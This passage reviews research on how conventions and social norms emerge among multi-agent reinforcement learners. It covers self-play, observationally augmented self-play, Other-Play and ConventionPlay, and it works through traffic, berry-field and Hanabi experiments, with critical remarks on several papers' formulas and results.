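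Two conventions π and π′ are *incompatible* if the mixture (πᵢ, π′₋ᵢ), in which player *i* follows π and everyone else follows π′, is not an equilibrium. If nine drivers keep left and the tenth keeps right, the tenth would gain by switching, so the two conventions are incompatible.

By this definition, even a tiny possible gain makes two conventions incompatible. The April 2026 version of *ConventionPlay* also accounts for the size of the loss. Two agents with different conventions must earn at least δ less together than either earns with a copy of itself, while two agents with the same convention may earn at most ε less, where ε is smaller than δ.

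### Why self-play is safe in Go but not in traffic

In *self-play*, all players of a game learn together in simulation. If their policies settle, they settle on an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium will do. To see why, let *u* be the first player's payoff, which the second player wants to keep low, and suppose that (*a*, *b*) and (*a′*, *b′*) are both equilibria:

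- *b* is the second player's best response to *a*, so *u*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *u*(*a*, *b′*).
- *a′* is the first player's best response to *b′*, so *u*(*a*, *b′*) ≤ *u*(*a′*, *b′*).

Together, these give *u*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *u*(*a*, *b′*) ≤ *u*(*a′*, *b′*). The same argument with the two equilibria exchanged gives *u*(*a′*, *b′*) ≤ *u*(*a′*, *b*) ≤ *u*(*a*, *b*), so all four payoffs are equal. A program that learned *a* in one simulation therefore loses nothing against an opponent that learned *b′* in another, and an opponent's mistakes can only help it.

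The first step fails in a coordination game because both players want *u* to be high. In the road example, drivers each get 1 if they both drive on the left or both drive on the right, but a driver following one equilibrium who meets a driver following the other gets −1. Earlier research on cooperating agents mostly avoided this problem by assuming that agents would keep the partners they had trained with.

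### What a few observations can add

Lerer and Peysakhovich give the agent a small set *D* of observations, each consisting of a state and the action a group member took in it. The simplest way to use *D* is *behavioural cloning*, where the agent learns to copy the observed actions. This works only if *D* covers enough situations. For example, a driver can't learn what to do at every crossing from a few observations of traffic.

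Their key assumption is that the group is already playing some equilibrium. If the only candidates are "everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right", one clear sighting of a car can decide between them, and the simulator can teach the rest. Ideally, the agent would find the equilibrium under which the observations are most likely:

maximise Σᵢ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ log πᵢ(*s*, *a*), where every πᵢ is a best response to π₋ᵢ

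The inner sum runs over the observations of player *i*, and πᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the probability the policy gives to the observed action. Searching all equilibria quickly becomes impractical as games grow, so Lerer and Peysakhovich looked for a way to steer self-play towards the equilibrium the group already plays.

Forcing simulated agents to act as observed can create a false equilibrium. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's example, five agents each choose A or B and earn 1 for every other agent that makes the same choice. The real equilibria are all-A and all-B, in which every agent earns 4. Suppose the real group plays A, and training forces one simulated agent to play A. The other four can still settle on B, because each of them earns 3 and would earn only 1 by switching. The forced agent earns 0 and would gain by switching to B, but it isn't allowed to. Training then stops at a point that is not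 an equilibrium of the real game, and four of the five agents have learned the wrong convention.

### A better starting point

False equilibria don't arise if the observations affect only where learning starts. Lerer and Peysakhovich analysed a simple version of this idea for two players:

1. Start with a random policy.
2. In every state that appears in *D*, replace the policy's action with the observed one.
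3. Let the players take turns switching to a best response to each other's policy until neither changes.

After step 2, the players can abandon the observed actions, so they can stop only at an equilibrium of the real game. The *basin of attraction* of a convention *A* is the set of starting policies from which the process ends at *A*. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, under one condition, observations from *A* never remove a policy from this basin and that at least one possible observation enlarges it.

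Stating the condition requires a way to compare policies. A policy π is *weakly closer* to *A* than π′ if, in every state, π does either what π′ does or what *A* prescribes. A game has *Markov strategic complements* if, whenever one player's policy becomes weakly closer to *A*, so does the other player's best response. The term comes from economics, where cars and car-washing materials are complements because making more of one raises demand for the other.

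Suppose two drivers share a road with three stretches, and a policy is a choice of side for each stretch. Changing sides is penalized so heavily that a driver's best response is to drive the whole road on the side its partner uses for most of it. Let *A* be the policy "right, right, right". Of the eight possible starting policies, the four with at least two rights lead to *A*, and the other four lead to "left, left, left".

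The first step of the proof shows that observations from *A* never prevent a start that would lead to *A* without them from doing so. One such start is "right, right, left". Replacing any of its actions with "right" can only bring it closer to *A*. By the condition, the partner's best response is then at least as close to *A* as it would have been without the data, and so is every later response. The process with data must therefore have reached *A* by the time the process without data does.

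The second step is to show that at least one observation helps. A start that doesn't lead to *A*, such as "left, left, left", can be turned into *A* by changing one stretch at a time to "right", so one of these changes must bring the policy into the basin. In this example, the second change does so, from "right, left, left" to "right, right, left". Observing the second stretch therefore lets a start succeed that would otherwise have failed, and raises the number of successful starts from four to six.

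The theorem gives no minimum for the improvement, which could be tiny. It also assumes two players, policies without random choices, and exact best responses that always converge. The traffic experiment has ten drivers, who learn by small adjustments to neural networks. Lerer and Peysakhovich don't show that any of their test games meets the theorem's condition, so the theorem explains why observations might help in those games but doesn't guarantee it.

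### The loss function

Step 2 has no direct equivalent in a neural network, because changing the network's response to one state also changes its responses to many others. An untrained network also can't generalise sensibly from a few examples, since it has not yet learned how the game works. *Observationally augmented self-play* (OSP) therefore keeps the observations in use throughout training. Each simulated player *i* adjusts its policy to reduce

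*L*ᵢ = *L*ᴾᴳ(πᵢ | π₋ᵢ) − λ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ log πᵢ(*s*, *a*)

The terms work as follows:

- *L*ᴾᴳ is the policy-gradient loss. It falls as the policy earns more reward against the other players' present policies. On its own, it would be ordinary self-play.
- The second term is a penalty for disagreeing with the observations of player *i*. If the policy gives an observed action a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3λ. At 0.5 it is 0.69λ, and at 0.9 only 0.11λ.
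- λ sets how much agreement with the data counts relative to reward.

The published formula has a plus sign before λ, which would penalise agreement if the players minimise the loss. The sign is evidently a slip, since the text describes a method that rewards agreement.

The data in the experiments cover every player, so the simulated partners are also drawn towards the real group's convention, and the agent practises with partners like those it will meet. This pull could in theory bring back false equilibria. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest gradually reducing λ to zero to prevent this, but in their experiments they kept λ at 1 and the policies still fitted the real conventions.

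### Traffic, language and hunting

In the traffic game, ten drivers move around a grid with a limited view of their surroundings. Each driver gains 1 point for reaching its goal and then gets a new goal. It loses 5 points for hitting another driver and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to phase in the collision penalty over the first half of training, because otherwise the drivers could learn never to move.

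Lerer and Peysakhovich ran the training 20 times. In some runs the drivers came to keep left and in others right, as in Sen and Airiau's matrix game. Drivers did well with the partners they had trained with but earned less among nine drivers with the other convention. They then trained new drivers with OSP and placed each among nine drivers that had already settled on a convention. Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough for the new drivers to learn the right convention. Cloning the same 20 observations produced poor drivers. With OSP, the observations only had to show which side to use, and the drivers learned everything else through self-play.

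In the second game, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener. The listener then moves, and both earn more the closer the listener gets to the goal. A language needs a different symbol for each landmark, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible conventions. Speakers from one training run could not communicate with listeners from another.

Here cloning was enough for the speaker, whose policy is a table of only three entries. If observations are independent and the landmarks equally common, ten observations cover all three landmarks about 95 percent of the time. The listener has to learn how to move from any position in response to each symbol, and cloning failed badly for this role even with hundreds of observations. With OSP, both roles reached high payoffs from relatively few observations.

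The third game is a *Stag Hunt*, in which one convention is better but riskier. Two agents move on an eight-by-eight grid with two plants and a stag. Stepping on a plant earns an agent 1. Stepping on the stag earns both agents 5, but only if they do it at the same moment. Early in training, a partner that moves at random is on the stag's square about one step in 64, so stepping on the stag is worth about 5/64 = 0.08 on average, compared with a certain 1 for a plant. Each agent therefore learns to collect plants, which gives the other even less reason to hunt. Hao and colleagues added a bonus to their agents' estimates to overcome a similar problem.

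Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run. To create partners that hunt, Lerer and Peysakhovich changed the rewards in 40 training runs, giving no reward for plants and 0.1 for reaching the stag alone. They then trained new agents in the original game, using OSP and observations of the hunters. With a moderate amount of data, these agents often learned to hunt. They received almost as much reward as two hunters that had trained together, and more than two agents that had trained together by ordinary self-play. So OSP can lead agents to conventions that they would almost never reach through self-play alone.

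In all the experiments, the newcomer's partners were agents trained in the same simulator, not people, and each group had a single convention. On Villatoro's networks, a newcomer could learn the minority's convention if its few observations came from a small group of hold-outs.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied a similar idea to recordings of real traffic. They trained one network to imitate a small sample of human driving, then trained a second by self-play, with a penalty for differing from the first. Unlike OSP's penalty, this one applies in every situation the second network encounters, because the imitating network predicts an action even in situations absent from the recordings.

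The test put one trained driver among cars that followed recorded human routes:

| Training | Human data | Collisions at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% |
| Imitation alone | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation alone | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% |

As in Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, combining a little data with self-play worked better than using either alone. The drivers trained with both also kept larger distances and yielded more at junctions. But they left the road in 1.4 percent of cases with 30 minutes of data, compared with 0.6 percent under self-play alone. On the 200 hardest scenarios, their at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent. The recorded cars could not react to the driver, so the test did not measure how other people would respond to it at a crossing.

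### Actions without their reasons

Each observation in OSP pairs an action with the state that led to it. Such pairs can be hard to collect, because an observer rarely knows everything a driver saw. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, pointed out that a French driver in England can learn a lot just from seeing that everyone stays on the left. They added *unpaired* data, meaning actions or messages recorded without the situations that led to them. The loss now has three terms:

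*L* = *L*ˢᵖ + λ₀ *L*ᵖ + λ₁ *L*ᵘ

The first two are for self-play and for the paired examples, as in OSP. For the third, a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the group's real outputs from the agent's. The agent's loss falls when the discriminator mistakes its outputs for the group's, so training pushes the agent toward producing the same mix of outputs as the group.

The 20-symbol game shows what such data can and can't do, although Tucker and colleagues didn't test it. Suppose the agent learns which three symbols the group uses, but not what they mean. Each paired example then reveals the symbol for one more landmark:

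| Paired examples | Possible languages, pairs only | Possible languages, three symbols known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,840 | 6 |
| 1 | 342 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 1 |

Unpaired data rule out nearly all the languages but don't determine what the symbols mean. The experiments showed the same pattern. In a task where a speaker guided a partner to a target, the agents had 4,096 unpaired messages and zero to six paired examples. With zero or one pair, agents using the new method could not match messages to positions. With two to four pairs, they did significantly better than agents using either OSP or cloning.

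In each of the three tasks, the method with some number of paired examples matched what the others achieved with twice as many. However, too few unpaired examples can do harm, because if they contain only one action, the discriminator pushes the agent to use that action everywhere.

### Avoiding arbitrary choices

In *zero-shot coordination*, independently trained agents must work together the first time they meet, with no group to observe beforehand. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed that such agents should avoid any choice that a stranger could just as well make differently.

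They illustrate this with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and are paid only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, but a separately trained partner will probably settle on another. If the strangers choose at random among the nine, their expected payoff is only 1/9, or about 0.11. The lever that pays 0.9 is the only one that both can single out, so they should pull it.

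Other-Play finds such choices by training each agent with a partner that has the same policy under different labels:

maximise the average of *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ

*J* is the expected reward, and Φ is the set of *symmetries*, the ways of relabelling states and actions that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. A policy that picks one of them usually fails with a relabelled partner, but one that picks the 0.9 lever always succeeds.

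Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give hints about colour or number and try to play cards in order, for up to 25 points. Self-play produces private codes. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play discourages many such codes by shuffling the colours during training:

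| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with extra card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Hu and colleagues also tested agents with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The sample was small, but the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three.

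The training runs in these comparisons shared most of their code, so the agents may have been more alike than agents from different companies would be. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026) therefore varied the details of the training program. In the only game they tested, Other-Play agents from different versions of the program averaged 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same version.

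Other-Play gives agents no way to choose a side of the road. Left and right are exact mirror images in the matching game, so a relabelled partner uses the same side half the time and either choice earns 0 on average. A newcomer needs observations of the group or some cue during the encounter. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues provide such a cue by letting each agent see what its partner is attending to. In their simplest game, two agents must pick the same one of five equivalent cards after seven steps in which they can point. Agents trained this way coordinated better with partners they had not trained with than agents using Other-Play alone did, in this game and in two more complex ones.

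People also bring their own conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared how often Hanabi plays fail with how often they would be expected to fail if players took hints only literally. Plays by people from an online community that teaches conventions failed 26 percentage points less often than expected, and plays by the most convention-reliant agents in the study failed 22 points less often. A partner who avoids conventions can't communicate this way.

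When people have written down their conventions, an agent can start from the text. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write game-playing programs and improve them by self-play. Programs based on a human Hanabi community's written rules played better with a bot that follows those rules than existing zero-shot methods did. The researchers then used the programs to guide self-play, much as OSP uses observations. The resulting agents scored highest both with that bot and with bots trained on records of human games.

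Language models also did well without written conventions. On six layouts of a cooperative cooking game, Other-Play agents from different runs, playing together, averaged between −11 and 62 points. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in separate sessions averaged between 137 and 211. Models may find the same solutions because the same choices stand out to them, as they did to Schelling's subjects.

### Adapting once play has begun

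OSP and Other-Play both fix the agent's policy before it meets its partner. The October 2026 version of *ConventionPlay* trains an agent to find out during play which conventions its partner knows and to steer towards the best of them:

1. Many agents train by self-play, and each ends up with one fixed convention.
2. The program pairs them all with each other and groups those with similar results, so that each group represents one convention.
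3. A second set of agents trains with partners from only some of the groups. These agents can adapt, but only to a few conventions.
4. The final agent trains with both sets.

The final agent can't tell at first whether a partner can adapt, so it learns to *probe*, or try a better convention for a few steps to see whether the partner follows. Suppose a partner starts with a convention that gives a reward of 0.4 per trial but can also use one that gives 1. Over 20 trials, an agent that adopts the partner's convention from the third trial on earns 18 × 0.4 = 7.2. If the agent instead probes for five trials and the partner then switches, it earns 15 × 1 = 15. If the partner can use only the first convention, an agent that probes for five trials before adopting it earns 15 × 0.4 = 6.

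The experiments used the repeated matching game, a task of meeting at one of six landmarks, and a manufacturing task with five ways to make an object. When every convention had a different value, the average rewards, as percentages of each task's range, were:

| Task | Partner | ConventionPlay | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | fixed | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Matching game | adaptive | 52.6 | 48.1 |
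| Meeting at a landmark | fixed | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Meeting at a landmark | adaptive | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Manufacturing | fixed | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| Manufacturing | adaptive | 53.7 | 14.5 |

For conventions that differ in value, the paper summarizes ConventionPlay's results as a gain of 10 to 50 percent with adaptive partners and a loss of up to 5 percent with fixed ones, but some losses with fixed partners were larger. In manufacturing, ConventionPlay scored 74 against 81 for the best alternative when only some of the methods differed in value, and 83 against 90 when all were equally good. With equally good landmarks, it scored 91 against 98. When its partner was committed to the worst convention in the matching game, ConventionPlay probed for three to six trials, while most other agents adopted the partner's convention within three. ConventionPlay's lead with adaptive partners was largest in manufacturing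 because other agents often waited for their partner to commit first, and neither did.

ConventionPlay needs no recordings of the group, but it has to be trained on the possible conventions. That is feasible with five, six or eight conventions, but much harder with 6,840 languages. Probing also makes sense only where a failed attempt does little harm. An agent that heads for the wrong landmark can turn back, but a driver can't safely use the wrong side of the road to see whether oncoming cars will move over.

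## Conventions formed by deep reinforcement learners in simulated worlds

In Sen and Airiau's crossing game, a driver has two actions and immediately sees the reward for its choice. Lerer and Peysakhovich's drivers also had to learn to drive, but those trained with OSP could join an existing convention. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied a harder case, in which agents form a convention while still learning how their world works. The agents did form conventions, and some came to act against their own preferences, but they missed much of the possible reward.

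### A field of coloured berries

The world is a grid of 50 by 30 squares with 685 berry plants in five colours, 137 of each. Each of the 24 agents has its own neural network, which starts with random settings and learns only from that agent's experience. An agent sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, about 8 percent of the field. Besides moving around, it can:

- eat a ripe berry, which earns 2 if the berry is its favourite colour and 1 otherwise
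- replant an unripe berry in another colour, which earns nothing
- zap a nearby agent, which removes that agent from the game for 200 steps.

An episode lasts 8,000 steps. Berries ripen faster when more plants in the field share their colour. The published formula for the ripening probability must contain a misprint, because it gives values above 1 for any colour with more than 48 plants. Its main term grows with the cube of the number of plants of that colour, so if that term dominates, doubling the number makes each plant ripen eight times as fast. A field with a single colour, or *monoculture*, is therefore far more productive than a mixed one.

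There are five such monocultures. Every agent does better in any of them than in a mixed field, but agents with different tastes prefer different ones. Köster and colleagues call this *conflictual coordination*. The textbook example is two people who want to go to a concert together, although one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. An agent that likes green berries is at a disadvantage for as long as the field stays red, whereas a driver who yields at a crossing today may go first tomorrow.

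Köster and colleagues proved that a monoculture is an equilibrium unless tastes are extreme. Suppose an agent that prefers green could replant a share δ of a red field. Let *F*(*x*) be the ripening rate of a colour that has a share *x* of the plants. The agent does better to leave the field alone if it values a green berry less than *t* times as much as a red one, where

*t* = [*F*(1) − *F*(1 − δ)] / *F*(δ)

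The ratio *t* is what the red berries lose divided by what the green ones gain. With *F*(*x*) = *x*³ and δ = 5 percent, *t* is 0.1426/0.000125, or about 1,140. In most of the experiments, agents valued their favourite only twice as much as the others.

### Starting up and free riding

To find out what keeps agents from reaching a monoculture, Köster and colleagues varied the starting field and the agents' tastes:

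| Field at the start | Tastes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow | all prefer yellow | largest harvest |
| All yellow | four equal groups | largest harvest, no planting or zapping |
| Five colours | all the same | smaller harvest |
| Five colours | four equal groups | smallest harvest |

Agents with four different tastes thus learned to leave a yellow field alone. They had trouble creating a monoculture, not keeping one.

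Even agents with identical tastes stopped planting once the leading colour had about 58 percent of the plants. This is the *free-rider problem*, since planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, while everyone shares the extra berries. If an agent gives up one berry to plant and the field then yields ten more, shared equally among 24 agents, it gets back about 0.4 of a berry. The planter loses more than half a berry even though the group gains nine. If the ripening rate follows the cube of a colour's share, plants of the leading colour at 58 percent ripen at only a fifth of their rate in a full monoculture.

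Agents with different tastes also face a *start-up problem*. While no colour is clearly ahead, planting may be wasted because others replant the same squares. Köster and colleagues varied how many agents preferred yellow and divided the rest evenly among three other colours. When the yellow group was below a certain size, agents hardly added to the leading colour. Above that size, planting rose quickly to the level at which free riding takes over, and success was possible but not guaranteed.

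In longer runs, less than half the population was enough. Eleven of the 24 agents preferred red, and the other three groups had five, four and four members. At first each group planted its own colour. Later the agents that preferred blue began to plant red, and then those that preferred yellow did too. Total planting fell, probably because agents undid less of each other's work.

### How conventional is a group?

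A red majority is no sign of a convention if most agents like red anyway. Köster and colleagues therefore compare the field with what tastes alone would produce:

1. They average the share of each colour over the course of play.
2. They calculate the shares expected if every agent pursued only its own favourite. For groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, these are 46, 21, 17 and 17 percent, with nothing for the fifth colour.
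3. The distance between the two sets of shares is the group's degree of conventionality.

Any measure of distance will do. Half the sum of the absolute differences gives these scores for four hypothetical fields:

| Field | Score |
|---|---|
| All one colour, preferred by a group of four | 0.83 |
| All red | 0.54 |
| 20 percent of each colour | 0.27 |
| 58 percent red, 10.5 percent of each other colour | 0.23 |

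A minority's colour scores highest because more agents have to act against their preferences. But every episode starts with the third field. Agents that never planted anything would therefore score higher than agents that had made red the leading colour, because the measure assumes that uncoordinated agents all plant their favourites. Köster and colleagues' main results don't depend on this assumption, since they are mostly colour shares.

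### Taste, brightness and force

Even when outnumbered 16 to eight, the smaller group of agents shifted the field towards its own colour when its reward for that colour was very high.

Köster and colleagues found that groups generally did better when every member earned the same reward for the favourite colour. They compared three groups of eight. In two, everyone earned 3, and in the third the reward ranged from 2 to 5 but still averaged 3. They had expected a few especially keen members to get planting started.

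With four equal groups, Köster and colleagues made each colour brighter in turn, and each time that colour became the most common. Schelling's subjects also settled on options that stood out, but they could think about what would stand out to others. In the simulation, the cause is probably just that brighter berries have a stronger effect on the agents' image-processing networks.

Letting agents remove one another by zapping hindered convergence on a convention, since one colour came to dominate more completely when Köster and colleagues disabled zapping. Agents zapped more when walls divided the field into four connected areas, which forced them to compete for nearby berries. They evidently used the zapper at least partly to remove rivals for food, which does not enforce a convention.

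### Habit without common knowledge

These agents are *model-free* learners. They gradually adjust stored estimates of how well actions have turned out, much as people form habits, and don't predict what their actions will lead to. A *model-based* learner plans ahead using knowledge of how its world works. Lewis's account, in which everyone knows what everyone else expects, suits model-based learners better. Köster and colleagues argue that some conventions don't need such knowledge. They cite David Hume's example of two rowers who find a common stroke by trial and error, and who would have to find a new one the same way if the wind changed.

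Their own agents were equally slow to adjust. In one experiment, the program filled each episode's 24 places at random from 12 networks with different tastes. The agents didn't learn to notice which taste was most common in an episode and plant accordingly, as a planner could have.

People may plan a convention first and follow it out of habit only later, and Köster and colleagues accept that this may be true of which side of the road to drive on. They claim only that habit can be enough without planning, and the simulations support this.

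But habit produced mediocre conventions. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, argue that learners who share no information usually fail to coordinate on a good equilibrium when there are several. They gave agents in a three-colour version of the berry game a public record of who had zapped whom, and in what situation. Each agent learned from this record to predict what the group would punish. It received a bonus for zapping in line with the prediction and a penalty for zapping against it.

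Over 20 runs, these agents harvested more than plain independent learners, even after subtracting the reward they lost when zapped. They zapped others about as often as the plain learners did, so the gain came from choosing different targets. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves also beat the plain learners, but did worse than agents with access to the public record.

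This is a strong reply to the idea that habit is enough to produce *good* conventions, but not to the claim that it can produce conventions. The new agents still learn by trial and error and don't reason about what others know. But Vinitsky and colleagues had to build in a shared understanding of which events count as punishment, along with a motive to punish. Part of the improvement concerns free riding, which is a conflict between private and common interest and calls for a norm in Young's sense. Better enforcement also did not always lead to a better choice, since some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred.

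### Road rules from a reward for arriving

In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Avik Pal and colleagues trained simulated drivers with a reward similar to the one in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game. A driver gained 1 for reaching its destination and lost 1 for hitting someone or leaving the road, with small penalties for slow progress and abrupt control. The reward did not include traffic rules, but seven familiar behaviours appeared. Drivers obeyed signals, kept to lanes, gave way to earlier arrivals, told the car behind where they were heading, separated into fast and slow lanes, kept a safe distance and slowed down for pedestrians.

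Three of these involve yielding. At traffic signals, drivers saw only one of three numbers, with no explanation of what it meant. Pal and colleagues learned which number meant "stop" only by watching the trained drivers. The meanings were therefore a convention, since another assignment would have worked as well. A driver alone at the junction had no reason to obey the signals. Drivers violated them less often when there were more drivers and when their vision was poorer, probably because a driver that can see an empty junction loses nothing by crossing on "stop".

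For right of way, Pal and colleagues checked whether the driver that reached a junction first also left it first. On a layout copied from a real junction, drivers respected this order 85 percent of the time, and the figure rose during training. However, there is no baseline for how often cars would leave in order without a rule, and cars that arrive well apart will usually leave in order anyway. First come, first served is also less arbitrary than "give way to the right", because it keeps average waiting times short.

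The third case was a crossing with up to ten pedestrians. Most drivers stayed more than 6 metres away from them and left enough room to stop.

The simulated drivers developed traffic rules mainly when their vision was poor and traffic was dense. They sensed their surroundings through simulated laser beams. When a quarter or half of the beams failed at random, the drivers kept to their lanes more consistently, but when three-quarters failed, training went badly. With few cars, drivers circled the junction as if it were a roundabout, while with eight they formed two lanes on the right-hand side.

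All the drivers shared one network, however, and during training a central component had access to every driver's observations. This removes much of the difficulty that other populations in this field face. Because the drivers have the same policy, no two of them can follow different conventions, and no subconvention can survive. The experiment is better evidence of which rules suit a junction than of how separate learners would come to agree on them.

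### When crowding prevents coordination

More traffic led to more orderly driving at that junction, but crowding can also stop agents from coordinating. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Azusa Yamaguchi trained agents to reach a single goal on square grids. Each agent gained 1 on arrival and lost 0.005 per step. The grids measured 8, 16, 24 or 32 squares a side, and agents took up between 3 and 50 percent of the squares. Yamaguchi trained 50 populations in each of 19 conditions, for up to 1,500 episodes each. Some typical outcomes were:

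| Grid | Squares occupied | Agents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 3% | 2 | quick, stable coordination |
| 16 × 16 | 6% | 16 | quick, stable coordination |
| 24 × 24 | 3% | 18 | repeated collapse and recovery |
| 24 × 24 | 25% | 144 | lasting jam |

Yamaguchi measured each condition in two ways. The first is the share of test episodes in which all agents reached the goal. The second is a stability index based on the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, which is the difference between an agent's old estimate and its new one. These differences vary a lot if the other agents keep changing their behaviour. To get the index, their variance is divided by the highest variance in any condition, and the result is subtracted from 1.

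The threshold on each scale is the 60th percentile of the 19 conditions, so about eight conditions pass it however well or badly the agents do overall. Yamaguchi calls a condition fragile if it lies less than about 0.4 from the point where the two thresholds meet. Beyond that distance, small and sparse grids count as coordinated, and large or crowded ones as jammed.

The first scale gets stricter as the number of agents rises. If each agent independently has a 98 percent chance of arriving, two agents both arrive in 96 percent of episodes, but 256 agents all arrive in fewer than 1 percent. Under the published rules, an episode also ends once total reward reaches 0.8 per agent, which in a large group can happen before the last agents arrive. On the second scale, the main text describes large grids as unstable, but the appendix reports low variance there, which would mean high stability. A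 jam at high density is plausible, but its exact boundaries are not reliable.

These agents also shared a network and a pool of experience, so they were less independent than Köster's. The network could treat them differently only because each had an identification number. Without these numbers, neither stable nor fragile coordination appeared at any density on the two smaller grids.

### Assertive drivers at a T-junction

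Drivers who differ in character may also disagree about when it is safe to go. Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards*, modelled a car turning left from a side road in front of a car on the main road, in a country where people drive on the left. City drivers are *assertive* and want a gap of 60 to 90 metres. Rural drivers are *non-assertive* and want 70 to 100. The agents are simple Q-learners that choose between going and yielding, but the result depends on the gap:

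| Gap | Result if both drivers go |
|---|---|
| At least the desired gap | high rewards, or high for the turning driver and medium for the other |
| Between 50 metres and the desired gap | usually good for the turning driver, but the other loses time |
| 50 metres or less | a large penalty for both |

Matrix games usually have only matches and mismatches. Here there are also outcomes that work but are not the best, which Abeywickrama and colleagues call *compatible*.

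They divided 2,000 drivers into two communities with more links inside each than between them. The communities settled on different outcomes when each contained a single type of driver, and on the same outcome when both contained a mixture of types. But the two outcomes differ only in whether the turning car pulls out faster or slower than the other car is moving. The program draws these speeds at random, and drivers can't take them into account when they choose. The two drivers' choices and the kind of gap are the same in both outcomes, so the communities may not have learned different rules.

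The word "settled" is also generous, since the most common outcome made up only about a fifth of the total. In a short summary with the same title, Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) conclude that its frequency falls as links between communities increase. The published numbers suggest a simpler explanation:

| Chance of a link between communities | Encounters within a community | Reported frequency | Frequency divided by share within |
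|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 67% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 1.5% | 40% | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 2% | 33% | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 2.5% | 29% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The last column hardly changes. The program probably counted only encounters between members of the same community, which become rarer as outside links are added. If so, the drivers behaved much the same throughout. The summary also reports that both communities are more likely to reach the same outcome when the two types' speeds and desired gaps overlap more. This result is expected, but it relies on the same questionable distinction between outcomes.

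### A pedestrian and a car

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, began with people instead of agents. In 3,456 short games, one participant controlled a pedestrian and another a car, both approaching the same crossing point. Each started with 50 points, lost some while speeding up or slowing down, and gained 50 for crossing first. A collision left the driver with −100 and the pedestrian with −150. By comparing smooth encounters with bad ones, Yang and colleagues arrived at three principles:

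- *Outcome predictability.* It becomes clear early who will go first. A network trained on the games estimates the chances of the three possible outcomes. Uncertainty is 1.58 bits if all three are equally likely, and 0.57 if one has a 90 percent chance and the others 5 percent each.
- *Value alignment.* One player claims priority and the other yields. An angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic) describes how each is moving. In good encounters the two angles add up to about 90°, for example 20° and 70°. If both players push ahead at 20°, the sum is only 40°.
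- *Advantage awareness.* The player with the better starting position or speed tends to go first. When neither has an advantage, the car usually does.

They then trained two reinforcement learners that differed only in their rewards. The first received task rewards for its own score and progress, and a penalty for collision risk. The second also received rewards based on the principles. By the end of training, the first had a collision probability of about 0.15 and the second about 0.05. In a tournament with eight other agents, the second earned the highest scores for itself and jointly with its partners. The first did fairly well for itself, but at its partners' expense.

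Yang and colleagues conclude that optimising the task reward is not enough. Their comparison does not clearly show this, because the second agent also had twice the penalty for collision risk and a reward for the joint score. Its reward formula has no separate term for advantage awareness. Any of these differences could explain part of the improvement.

The partners in training also came from a fixed pool and never learned. A selfish agent could keep pushing ahead without its partners becoming more aggressive in return, so the experiment doesn't test whether a convention would emerge if everyone learned. Pal and colleagues' drivers did develop rules from a task reward, but they learned together, and the stated aim of training was to maximise the drivers' total reward.

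The principles also helped language models. Yang and colleagues put the principles into the instructions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and trained a small, fast network to copy its decisions. In live games with people, this agent and its partner together scored nearly four times as much as with plain instructions, and 43 percent more than two people playing together. When copies of the same agent played together, versions without advantage awareness did worse. Two copies with the same policy need a difference in position, speed or role to decide which goes and which waits.
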